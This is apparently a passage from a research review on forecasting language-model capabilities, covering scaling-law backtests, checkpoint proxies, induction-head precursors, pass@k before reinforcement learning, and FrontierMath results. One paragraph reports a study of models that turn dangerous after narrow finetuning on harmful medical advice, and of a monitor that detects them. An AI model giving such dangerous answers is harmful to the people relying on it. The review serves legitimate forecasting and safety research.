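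Apple researchers measured this kind of compounding in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*. Their two-step forecasts, which predicted the loss on correct answers from compute and then converted it to accuracy with an S-shaped curve, missed by 4.7 points on average. Forecasts that fitted a curve directly from compute to accuracy missed by 1.5 points. In one case, on ARC Challenge, the two-step method fitted the small models better than the direct curve did but extrapolated worse.

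It is somewhat surprising that reference solutions predict anything here. As with Hu and colleagues' programs, a model will almost never write out a long reference word for word, so practically all successes must come from other solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues say it is unclear why the benchmark's solution should resemble those. As their formula defines it, G also depends mostly on the references to which the model gives the highest probability. If two references have probabilities of e⁻³⁰ and e⁻⁶⁰, raising the second to e⁻⁴⁰ makes it hundreds of millions of times more probable but leaves the average almost unchanged.

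Leaked test data can also distort the proxy. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* reports that adding a single copy of the MATH test set to the training text pushed loss below the level assumed to be irreducible in scaling laws. All Pythia models here were trained on the same text, which limits the problem within the family. But a new model's web data might include solutions that were missing from its predecessors' data, and its G would then improve because of the leak rather than greater capability.

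### The same benchmark in other families

Apple's models, which had up to 17 billion parameters, did learn to solve GSM8K problems. The researchers fitted a compute law without a floor,

−log(accuracy) = A/C^α

to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and forecast models with up to 6.7 times as much. The average error on GSM8K was 5.6 points, at accuracies that the published percentages put at around 58%. In the units of the Pythia backtest, that is an error of nearly a fifth, at a much shorter lead. It is still a useful forecast, and the held-out models were above a 50% threshold. But the fit used only models that scored at least five points above chance, so the ability was already visible. It also depended on the training text, a tenth of which came from a collection of worked mathematics. When the researchers trained models on ordinary web pages alone, mathematics scores stayed at the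 level of guessing.

The Apple group also found evidence that the number of attempts, k, changes how performance scales. It used one formula to predict HumanEval performance from both compute and k. When fitted to smaller models and at most 32 attempts, the formula had an average error of 2.8 points on the held-out results.

Delphi, a public series of models trained with 3 × 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, provides a stricter test. Below 10²² FLOP, its models solve between 0.5% and 2% of GSM8K problems, roughly where Pythia stopped. The largest solves 25.9%, which is a capability jump, although it ends well short of 50%.

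van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tried to forecast it with an ordinary S-shaped curve from compute to accuracy. Fitted to models with up to 10²⁰ FLOP, the curve was 13 points too low. Adding models with up to 10²² FLOP, only a tenth of the target's compute, reduced the error by just one point. The same kind of curve fitted to only the three smallest models was too high. In the units of the Pythia backtest, the two low forecasts have errors of about 50%. This doesn't refute Schaeffer's compute law, which has a different shape, but it shows how little a low success rate may reveal about the climb that follows.

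Their alternative was to make the benchmark easier by degrees. In the version that worked best on Delphi, a stronger model reads the reference solution and helps to choose each token. Before a model picks a token, it gives every candidate a raw score, and the combined score is

score = (tested model's score) + H × (helper's score)

At H = 0 the tested model works alone. As H rises, even weak models begin to solve problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted one S-shaped surface, with a floor, to accuracy at every combination of compute and H. Above the floor, a given increase in H raises accuracy as much as multiplying compute by a fixed factor, so small models' results with help indicate how larger models will perform without it. When fitted only to models with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute, the surface gave a prediction within 3 points of 25.9%.

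This is the best backtest result so far for a jump on GSM8K, but it depended on unusually careful data collection. The researchers trained extra copies of most of the smaller models from different random starting points and averaged them. With only the original copies, the average error across nine caps rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. Predictions from two simpler kinds of hint, which show the tested model part of the solution, were far off in opposite directions at leads beyond a factor of ten, and did well only when averaged together. The main comparison across model families leaves out cases where every model scored zero without hints. Van Adrichem and colleagues consider those cases trivial to predict, but a method that assumes improvement could wrongly predict it there.

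They also tested the reference-solution proxy, and it did poorly. They took seven models with nearly equal, very low scores on AIME, a mathematics competition, and seven more on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. They then ranked the models in each group by their loss on reference solutions. On AIME, the ranking agreed with the true one about as well as if 14 of the 21 possible pairs were in the right order. On Humanity's Last Exam, it was equivalent to 10 of 21, slightly worse than chance. The models came from different families and their scores differed by at most 1.3 points, so ranking them is much harder than following one family over a wide range of compute. Still, a forecaster comparing a new developer's model with older ones would face the same difficulty.

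Pass@k at large k was not a safe substitute for single-attempt success. On Humanity's Last Exam, the ranking by pass@50 had almost no relation to the ranking by single-attempt success, so an accurate forecast of one would be little help in predicting the other.

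## 2026: warnings from earlier checkpoints of the same training run

A developer partway through a large training run can try to forecast, from the checkpoints saved so far, what the model will be able to do when training ends. This is a narrower problem than the earlier ones because the architecture, data and settings are fixed, so differences between model families don't confound the forecast. The natural unit of lead is the *training step*, one adjustment of the model's parameters after it has processed a batch of text. If the batches stay the same size, compute grows in proportion to steps, so a forecast made at step 80,000 for step 1.4 million has a lead of about 18 times in compute.

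A warning from an earlier checkpoint comes too late to affect the decision to start the run, but it could still give the developer time to stop or to prepare safeguards. Barez and colleagues point out that testing intermediate checkpoints for the ability itself offers limited assurance about the final model if the ability can appear after a little more training. Scores also depend on the test format, and *No Second Run* (2026) reports that the formats' relative performance on HumanEval changes during training. A sudden rise in one format might therefore not appear in another.

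### Reading an expert's solution at each checkpoint

Patel and colleagues looked for a signal in how well a model predicts a solution that it may not be able to write. The model reads an expert's worked solution (written by a stronger model in their experiments), and at every token they compare its prediction with the token the expert used. They compute ten statistics, including the loss, the rank of the expert's token among the model's predictions, and whether that token is in the model's top one, two, three or five. They then average each statistic over the last 1,000 tokens in eight ways, some of which give extra weight to rare tokens or to places where the model is uncertain. This produces 80 proxies from a single reading of the solution.

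The choice of statistic can determine whether an improvement is visible. Suppose the expert's four tokens have ranks 1, 1, 3 and 40 at one checkpoint, and 1, 1, 3 and 6 at the next. The average rank improves from 11.25 to 2.75, but the share of tokens in the top five stays at 75%.

The main test used OLMo-3-7B, a public model with many saved checkpoints, and ten multiple-choice benchmarks. Patel and colleagues fitted curves to checkpoints up to step 80,000 and tested the curves' predictions on the final checkpoint, at step 1.4 million. They compared the proxy's predictions with those based on loss on ordinary web text and those based on the number of training steps alone. The table gives the errors in percentage points of accuracy.

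| Task | Expert-solution proxy | Loss on web text | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| Winogrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| ARC Challenge | 2.2 | 13.1 | 7.1 |
| ARC Easy | 4.9 | 0.1 | 3.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
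| Average | 2.4 | 5.9 | 5.5 |

The proxy was best on only five of the ten tasks. Its average error is lower mostly because it avoided large errors. It missed by more than five points on one task, while each of the other two did so on five. The near-zero errors in every column are partly due to luck, because Patel and colleagues scored a single final checkpoint and scores vary between checkpoints. Heineman and colleagues found that a one-billion-parameter model's ARC Challenge score varied over a range of 1.7 points across its last 30 checkpoints.

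The test has a bigger limitation, which it shares with the reference-solution law in the Pythia backtest. Predicting accuracy at step 1.4 million requires the proxy's value at that step, which isn't available at step 80,000. The later loss is also unknown at that point, and only the number of steps is known in advance. As described, the test shows that the relationship between proxy and accuracy held steady over a long stretch of training, which is useful but less than a forecast.

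Patel and colleagues tested the missing part, extrapolating the proxy itself, on six other tasks, all hard reasoning benchmarks. They extrapolated from the first 350,000 steps to step 1.3 million with an average error of 3% of the proxy's range over training. In the later training that teaches the model to reason, they extrapolated from step 22,000 to step 40,000, with an error of about 4% on most benchmarks and 11% on AIME, which has only 30 problems.

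The researchers converted the proxy into accuracy on the easier tasks and extrapolated it on the hard ones, but never did both on the same hard task. They say they have not demonstrated accuracy forecasts for hard reasoning. A jump would be most likely there, and a model could keep getting better at following an expert's algebra without ever reaching an answer by itself. There is some evidence that the proxies are connected to accuracy, since the selected proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with it across the checkpoints of the reasoning phase. But one can't tell from a correlation at what value of the proxy the model starts to solve problems.

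### Choosing one proxy out of eighty

If each of the 80 proxies had an independent 5% chance of landing within a point of the right answer by luck, at least one would do so 98% of the time. (The real proxies overlap a great deal, so the true figure would be lower.)

Patel and colleagues guard against this with an *inner split*. They fit every proxy on the first half of the early checkpoints, pick the one that best predicts the second half, and refit it on all the early checkpoints. They do not use the final checkpoint to choose the proxy. This is a sound precaution, but if the checkpoints are evenly spaced, it tests the proxies over a doubling of training and then uses the chosen one to predict over an 18-fold increase. They did not systematically check how the results change with the split or the length of the fitting window.

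On nine of the ten tasks, the measure selected using the split tracked how often the expert's token was among the model's top few predictions. The exact version varied by task. For MMLU it used the top two predictions and gave more weight to common tokens, while for CommonsenseQA it used only the top prediction and gave more weight to rare tokens. A forecaster could reasonably have chosen this general type of measure in advance, but not the exact version.

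### The constant that early data can't settle

To extrapolate a proxy along a run, Patel and colleagues use the curve

f(t) = a − b · t^(−c)

where t is the training step and a is the value the proxy would eventually reach. The loss curves that Lourie and colleagues fitted to separate samples of small runs diverged because of the corresponding constant, the floor under the loss, which varied wildly from sample to sample. Researchers can't estimate it reliably until the curve begins to flatten.

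An invented example shows why. Let C be compute, starting at 1, and take two loss curves, 2.0 + 2.0 · C^(−0.15) and 1.5 + 2.5 · C^(−0.11). From C = 1 to C = 100 they stay within about 0.02 of each other, and few experiments could distinguish them. At C = 1,000,000 they differ by about 0.2, and the values they approach as C grows differ by 0.5.

The problem can change which design appears better at large scales. Lourie and colleagues compared two places to put a *normalization layer*, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a stable range. The extrapolated curves favored one design at very large scales when each had its own floor, but the other stayed ahead when both shared a floor. The researchers relied on the comparison near the scales they had measured, and concluded that small experiments have limited ability to predict large-scale outcomes when the training text changes.

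Forecasting within a run avoids the extensive tuning that small models need, but it may introduce a new difficulty. Lourie and colleagues cut their squared prediction error by 98% when they lowered the learning rate toward the end of each training run, as developers normally do. A checkpoint from the middle of a run hasn't had its learning rate lowered this way, so it isn't equivalent to a finished model trained for less time.

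Small runs are more dependable for ranking. Patel and colleagues ranked 25 collections of training text by how well a one-billion-parameter model would do after training on each. Using models trained with about a hundred-thousandth of the compute, their best proxy put more than 85% of the pairs in the right order. Testing the small models directly on the benchmarks took roughly 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy. The order is enough for a developer choosing training text, but warning of a capability jump also requires predicting when it will happen.

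### Knowing the order without having a warning

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) separated those two things more clearly than any earlier study. It examined *induction*, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. For example, a model with induction that has read "blue lamp" once will expect "lamp" when "blue" appears again. Two attention heads produce this together. The first looks at the previous token and records at "lamp" that it followed "blue". The second searches for that record and copies "lamp". The first head forms earlier in training, so its strength is a possible precursor of induction. This strength is a continuous measure taken from inside the model instead of from its answers.

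A formula for the timing already existed. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found that induction heads form after about

574,000 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

steps, where B is the number of text sequences in a batch and C is the length of each in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, that is about 2,800 steps, and doubling the batch brings it forward by 23%. Predicted and observed times, counted in tokens, had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference. But the formula gives every run with the same settings the same date.

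Howe trained 30 two-layer models on an artificial language, using the same settings but different random seeds. Howe counted induction as present once repetition made the correct token about seven times as probable in two consecutive tests. This happened between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The warning sign was the previous-token head's score rising above 0.10.

The alarm came before the jump in all 30 runs, by a median of 975 steps, or about 15% of the training up to that point. Its timing had a rank correlation of 0.977 with the timing of the jump. A rule based on training loss, with the best threshold chosen in hindsight, had the same correlation but a median lead of only 50 steps, and in at least one run it went off 25 steps after the jump. The rule gave so little warning because the loss fell only when induction was already emerging.

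Howe had registered correlation alone as the measure for comparing the two rules, and the precursor did not outperform the other rule on it. Howe reports this as a failed prediction and argues that any such test should report both correlation and lead. A more important result for continuous proxies in general is that the models' copying improved slightly before the jump, but the timing of that early rise was unrelated to when the jump came (correlation −0.03).

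The precursor gave a lead of 975 steps, but the other runs were already enough to predict, before training began, that induction would appear between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The precursor narrowed that 1,750-step window to 300 steps.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, likewise found that their monitor detected dangerous checkpoints accurately but usually gave no advance warning. They studied models that give dangerous answers on unrelated subjects after narrow training on material such as harmful medical advice. Their monitor, which reads the model's internal activity at each checkpoint, missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. In the 24 runs that turned dangerous, it fired before the model became dangerous in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four,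 so its median lead was zero. They recommend it as a lightweight way to decide when to run a full test.

### Intervals and blind tests

Howe used 15 of the 30 runs to measure how much the gap between alarm and jump varied, then turned the alarm into a dated forecast by setting an interval meant to contain at least 90% of future jumps. The intervals contained the jump in all 15 remaining runs. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since a true rate of 90% would produce that result about one time in five.

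Howe then committed to the rule that the jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm, and published it before training new models. These forecasts were registered, but in Howe's personal public repository rather than with a third party.

| Blind test | What changed | Jumps inside the interval | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Wider model, less repetition in the text | 10 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
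| Second | A different artificial language | 9 of 10 | 0 of 3 |
| Third (revised rule) | A new learning rate | 5 of 5 | none |

Howe looked for changes that would break the rule, and the results led to a revision. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But across 80 runs, the alarm came at a fairly constant fraction of the way to the jump, with a median of 0.843. The revised rule therefore multiplies the alarm time by 1.19, with an interval from 1.11 to 1.36. Howe found the ratio after seeing the data, so the third test was necessary. Howe has no confirmed explanation for the ratio.

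The revised rule is more robust but much less precise. For an alarm at step 5,500, it puts the jump between steps 6,105 and 7,480. That interval is more than four times as wide as the original, and nearly as wide as the whole spread of jumps among the first 30 runs.

### Training models that cannot learn the ability

To count false alarms, Howe trained 15 models in which the ability never appears, a kind of case that most tests of proxies lack. Ten trained on text with no repetition, which gave them no reason to learn induction, and five had only one layer, which made induction impossible. The precursor stayed below its threshold in the first ten, and none of the 15 set off an alarm.

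Howe had expected the head to form anyway, and suspected that the language was too easy a test. In a second language, knowing the previous token helped with ordinary predictions, so training favored the precursor whether or not a model could learn induction. With this language, the alarm went off in all ten models that couldn't learn induction.

Howe had specified beforehand a combined rule, which required both the previous-token head and a small improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. It gave no false alarms on the ten models that did not learn induction. On ten others that did, it ranked the jumps perfectly, with a median lead of 1,900 steps. The early improvement in copying had not predicted the timing of the jumps, but it helped rule out false alarms.

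Across all the experiments, the properly combined rule gave no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. This result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%, and single-layer models are easy cases.

Controlling false alarms can also make a forecaster less reliable when training changes. Howe also studied 466 runs of *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later starts to generalize. The forecaster that best controlled false alarms gave a median lead of 10,400 steps under normal training. Its lead collapsed when the training method changed, because it relied on the size of the network's weights to avoid false alarms and the new method altered their size. Nghiem and colleagues had a similar problem when they applied their best monitor to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Without adjustment, it missed every dangerous checkpoint, and recalibrating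 it on that model reduced the misses to 16.4%.

### What the forecaster must already know

Howe's method works when researchers have already identified an ability's internal precursor by studying models that have the ability. It also needs earlier runs to supply the ratio of 1.19, blocked runs to measure false alarms, and frequent checkpoints. Howe acknowledges that most worrying abilities have no known precursor, and that a developer of the largest models has only one run to look at.

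Public models offer partial support. Howe examined five sets of Pythia checkpoints. In each, the previous-token head was well formed at 1.07 billion tokens, but copying did not appear until the next checkpoint, at 2.1 billion. In OLMo 2, the head was present at 1 billion tokens and the ability at 21 billion, but there were no measurements in between, so the lead could be anything up to about 21 billion tokens.

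These models can't show whether the precursor predicts differences between runs. Howe attributes this to having only one run per configuration, but *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released ten runs with different seeds for each of five Pythia sizes. The obstacle is that *PolyPythias* saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, when the jump occurs.

Every unblocked model in Howe's first experiment also learned induction eventually, so only the timing was uncertain. On the addition task that Zhao and colleagues studied, models trained from some seeds never learned the ability. A rule that multiplies the alarm time by 1.19 would still predict when the ability would appear in those runs.

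## 2024 to 2026: what repeated sampling showed before reasoning models

Most of the forecasts described so far relate ability to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 showed how much a second stage, *reinforcement learning on checkable problems*, can improve a model. The model attempts mathematics or programming problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes successful attempts more likely. Models trained this way, called reasoning models, write out long working before they answer.

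Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, trained the public model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems. After 150 training steps, its single-attempt success rate on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 34.5% to 74.4%. Each step used 128 problems with eight attempts each, and each attempt could run to 8,192 tokens. The run therefore generated at most 1.3 billion tokens, and generating and training on that many takes about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining Llama-2 7B, a model of about the same size, took more than a thousand times as much compute.

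On a plot of score against pretraining compute, the two versions of Qwen2.5-7B have the same horizontal position, but their scores differ by 40 points. Including the compute from the second stage would barely change their horizontal positions. A curve fitted to models without this stage will therefore underpredict the scores of models with it, the error Pimpale's group warned about in their 2025 forecasts.

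Part of the 40-point gain probably comes from better formatting. Yue and colleagues gave the untrained model no solved examples, and they note that models prompted this way often produce unformatted or nonsensical answers. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) also concludes that short training of this kind mainly teaches format, though longer training can modestly improve reasoning. Writing out more working can raise a model's scores even without training, as it did for PaLM on Web of Lies.

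### What many attempts contained

There is a good reason to expect pass@k to foresee these gains. The algorithm in Yue's experiment, GRPO, makes a group of attempts at each problem and gives each attempt a weight:

weight = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. If two of eight attempts pass, each success gets a weight of +1.7 and each failure −0.6, and training shifts the model toward the successes. If all eight fail, no attempt beats the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 7.7% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, and at 0.01% the chance falls to 0.08%. So pass@k before training should indicate which problems the training can improve.

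Yue and colleagues compared pass@k before and after training in Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and in Llama-3.1-8B, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. They ran similar comparisons on programming and on problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the starting models caught up and overtook them as k rose to "the tens or hundreds". They don't give exact crossover points, but on the Minerva mathematics benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

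For Qwen2.5-7B they published figures at several points in training. Omni-MATH is a harder set of competition problems.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

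The number of attempts the starting model needs to overtake the trained one depends on how long the training lasts. At 256 attempts on MATH500, the trained model was slightly ahead after 150 training steps and behind after 300. Yue and colleagues also tried five other training algorithms. At 256 attempts, all six trained models beat the starting model on MATH500, and three of the six did on Omni-MATH, though by six problems at most. The starting model might have overtaken them with more attempts, but these figures don't support a general rule that it does so by 256 attempts.

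The lists of solved problems are better evidence that the gains were already present in the starting model. The starting model solved 23 of the 30 AIME24 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On part of a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses explain little of this. Yue and colleagues read the working behind the starting model's correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems.

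Pass@256 greatly overestimated how often the model would succeed in a single attempt after training. Before training, the model solved 69% of Omni-MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. After 450 training steps, it solved 28% in one attempt. The gap was more than 40 points for all six algorithms. Anyone who expected the model to become reliable on every problem it had solved at least once in 256 attempts would have been wrong about many of them.

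Pass@k can also underestimate how well a model will do after *distillation*, in which developers train it on solutions that a stronger model wrote. The starting model's attempts can't show what those solutions will add. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its starting model at every k that Yue and colleagues plotted.

### Problems that no attempt had solved

Other researchers looked for abilities that reinforcement learning added without a stronger teacher. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) introduced DELTA, a set of artificial programming problems. In one group, Manufactoria, a model designs a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented the programming language for these puzzles, so no model could have learned it in pretraining.

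The experiment used a puzzle type in which the factory must accept tapes containing a given sequence of colors. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each (12,800 in total), which implies an average success rate below about 0.02%. Ordinary training with a pass-or-fail reward did not work, as the GRPO formula predicts.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each factory passed. This partial credit rose for about 100 steps and leveled off, while the rate of full solutions stayed below 0.01%. When they switched back to the pass-or-fail reward, the rate of full solutions stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then jumped, and the model eventually solved every test puzzle.

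Pass@128 did not detect this ability at all. Partial credit rose before the jump to 100%, but it also rose on a harder puzzle type, where the model never produced a full solution.

The choice of preparatory training also mattered. Sun and colleagues replaced the partial-credit stage with practice on other puzzles. Practice at matching color patterns led to near-complete success on the target puzzles, but practice at treating colors as binary numbers, which was about as hard, did not. Measuring the original model could not have shown whether it would learn the ability, because that depended on how its developers trained it next.

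DELTA is artificial, but researchers have reported similar results elsewhere. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that training on a staged sequence of problems can enable a model to solve problems that its starting version could not. In *AuXSpec* (2026), models wrote formal descriptions of what programs should do. A 27-billion-parameter model left 43 of 300 problems unsolved after 256 attempts. A version with further reinforcement learning solved 33 of those and failed on only one problem that the starting model had solved.

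Chance can produce some of these results. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem has a 60% chance of failing 256 times in a row. If researchers gave the same model another 256 attempts, it would have a 40% chance of solving the problem that had seemed unsolvable. A second batch of attempts by the starting model is therefore a useful control. Chance can't explain the DELTA result, and it probably doesn't explain the result in *AuXSpec*, whose trained model solved more problems in eight attempts than the starting model did in 256.

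Benchmark totals can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through standard training. Some problems that the model had never solved in 256 attempts became solvable, but more became unsolvable, so the benchmark's overall pass@256 didn't show the gains. This may partly explain why these results differ from Yue's.

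*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) offers another explanation, based on controlled experiments. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when pretraining had covered the task lightly and the training problems were at the edge of the model's ability. On familiar kinds of problems, the starting model solved nearly everything given enough attempts, so further training could add little. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports another gain of this kind. The trained model reliably solved the hardest test problems within 16 attempts, while these were out of practical reach for the starting model even with 1,024.

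If this explanation is right, pass@k is most reliable for school and competition mathematics, which are common in pretraining text, and least reliable for unfamiliar tasks, where a warning would be more valuable.

### Solved sometimes and never solved

Listing the problems that improved, whether or not pass@k predicted them, doesn't show how well it separates problems that will improve from those that won't. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* identified 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before training and right afterward. The untrained model solved all 29 at least once in 64 attempts, but its average success rate on them was already 23.5%, so these abilities were hardly hidden. The result also doesn't show how many other problems the untrained model occasionally solved but failed to improve on.

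Liu, Qian and Chen (2026), in *Learning from the Gap Between Pass@K and Pass@1*, measured both groups. They trained models on their own correct solutions, a simpler method than reinforcement learning, and then tested them on separate problems. For Qwen2.5-7B on 600 problems from MATH, the published rates imply these counts, averaged over three training runs:

| Before training | Problems | Correct in one attempt after training |
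|---|---|---|
| Correct in one attempt | 377 | 349 (93%) |
| Wrong at first, but solved within eight more attempts | 104 | 42 (40%) |
| Never solved | 119 | 5 (4.5%) |

Problems the model sometimes solved before training were about nine times as likely to improve as those it never solved, and they accounted for nearly 90% of the newly correct answers. Repeated sampling is therefore a good guide to which problems will improve next, but a much weaker guide to how many, since 60% of the sometimes-solved problems were still wrong after training. The model also got 28 problems wrong that it had previously got right, so its net gain was only 3.3 points.

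This training deliberately used problems that the model had missed at first and solved on a later attempt, which may favor similar problems in the test. When Liu and colleagues drew the same number of training problems from all those the model had solved, the two rates were 34% and 5.6%. Also, a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts about two-thirds of the time, so many of the 119 problems were probably within its reach.

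The same pattern held across three models, where the gap between pass@8 and pass@1 forecast the gain from training fairly well. On two multiple-choice logic tests, the share of problems solved only with extra attempts was about a quarter for Llama-3.1-8B, less than a tenth for Mistral-7B and about 2% for Qwen2.5-7B. Training raised their scores by 12 to 15 points, about 5 points and 0.3 points respectively. The comparison isn't quite fair, because models with smaller gaps also got fewer training problems, but Qwen still gained only 1.0 and 1.5 points when Liu and colleagues trained it on every problem it had solved.

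### The FrontierMath ceiling

Epoch AI, a research group, applied the same idea to much stronger models. Its FrontierMath benchmark contains mostly unpublished math problems, many at research level. Most answers are large integers or complicated expressions, so a correct answer is rarely a lucky guess. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (October 2025) analyzed 290 problems from the first three of the benchmark's four tiers.

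GPT-5 had the best score in a single run, 29%. Over 32 runs, it solved 46% of the problems at least once. Each doubling of the runs added less than the last, from 5.4 percentage points for the first doubling to 1.5 for the final one. If that decline continued, GPT-5 would level off below 50%.

Epoch then pooled all its runs from every model and found that at least one run had solved 165 of the problems, or 57%. To estimate a ceiling for those models, it added about 1 percentage point for further attempts by GPT-5, 6 for ChatGPT Agent and 6 for all the others, which gives 70%. It assumed that none of these gains would overlap, which pushes the estimate up.

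Epoch picked ten problems that no run had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but none succeeded. This rules out a large group of problems that GPT-5 could solve with somewhat more attempts, but it doesn't rule out rare successes. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, so it would solve the problem about once in 1,024 attempts. If all ten problems were like that, all 1,000 attempts would still fail 38% of the time.

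Within a year, a single model had scored far above 70%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 solved 87% of Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% of Tier 4, the hardest group, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4.

The benchmark had also changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a June 2026 revision that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tiers 1 to 3, Epoch corrected 123 problems and removed 5. Its October 2025 analysis had allowed for errors in 10%, which was meant to be a cautious estimate. After the revision, these tiers had 285 unpublished problems, and Fable 5 solved 87% of them, or about 248. Models had solved only 165 by October 2025, so Fable 5 solved at least 80 problems that no model Epoch had tested by then was credited with solving. But a model gets no credit for correctly solving a problem with a wrong answer key, so the corrections could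 in principle account for all 80.

The answer is clearer for Tier 4. Before GPT-5.2 Pro's run, models had solved 13 of the 48 problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 11 of those 13 and 4 of the other 35, which brought the number ever solved to 17, or at most 19 after Epoch fixed the grading or wording of two problems in January 2026. Fable 5's 88% is 36 of the 41 unpublished problems left in Tier 4 after the June revision, so at least 17 of the problems it solved were still unsolved after the January fixes. The June revision corrected only 12 Tier 4 problems, so at least five of those 17, and probably more, were solved without any correction. GPT-5.5, which scored about 75% on Tier 4, may have solved some of the 17 first.

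OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, which could favor its models. GPT-5.2 Pro's results showed no sign of such an advantage: it solved 5 of those 28 problems and 10 of the 20 that Epoch had withheld. Anthropic has no such access, which makes Fable 5's result easier to interpret.

The January corrections also show that repeated sampling can't reveal an ability if the grader rejects the right answer. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* reports that a grader fault had affected one problem, which GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had actually solved.

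Epoch's ceiling was for the models of October 2025, so the later scores don't refute it, but they show that it didn't predict what the next generation of models would reach. Past successes were more useful, and predicted fairly well which problems the next model would solve. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 85% of the Tier 4 problems that some earlier model had solved and 11% of the rest. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that, in an earlier set of runs, models again solved all eight problems with a previous success. Repeated failures, however, were little help in predicting how long a problem would remain unsolved. Epoch's separate trend projection, that the overall score would reach 70% in the first half of 2026, was a better guide to that score than the ceiling.

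### Forecasts across model generations

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested whether the way a model solves easy problems reveals how it will do on hard ones. The researchers grouped models by release date into half-year periods. For each period, they took problems that the three best models of the previous period had all solved. A language model compared pairs of correct solutions and judged which came from the more capable model. The researchers calibrated these judgments on the earlier models and used them to predict the newer models' ability on harder problems.

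For 16 models released between mid-2025 and mid-2026, this worked well. The mean squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for assuming that each new model matched the average of the previous period. In early 2025, when the first reasoning models arrived in the sample, it failed in mathematics:

| Models released in early 2025 | Squared error in mathematics |
|---|---|
| Three without reasoning training | 0.24 |
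| Five reasoning models | 6.20 |

The judges underrated every reasoning model by 2.1 to 3.0 units. In the simplest version of the scale, a model 2.5 units better than forecast would solve half the problems that the forecast gave it an 8% chance of solving. Hiding the models' long reasoning from the judges roughly halved the error, though with five models this could be chance.

The judges had learned what strong solutions looked like in models that didn't reason at length. The new training method changed this, and no one could have predicted the change from the earlier data. The forecasting method also needs solutions from the new model, so it can't forecast a model's performance before training. It did no better than the simple average in four of the ten periods tested in mathematics and science, including early 2026 for mathematics, so reasoning models can't explain every failure.

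Zhang and colleagues tested whether limits based on pretraining compute hold over time. They drew curves that 98% of models should score below, then checked them against models released in the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share below the curve stayed within two points of 98%. Two points is a large margin here, because a share of 96% means that twice as many models exceeded the limit as expected. Across all six benchmarks, the curves missed by an average of 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute. The tests covered only compute budgets present in the earlier data, so they provide little evidence about larger models.

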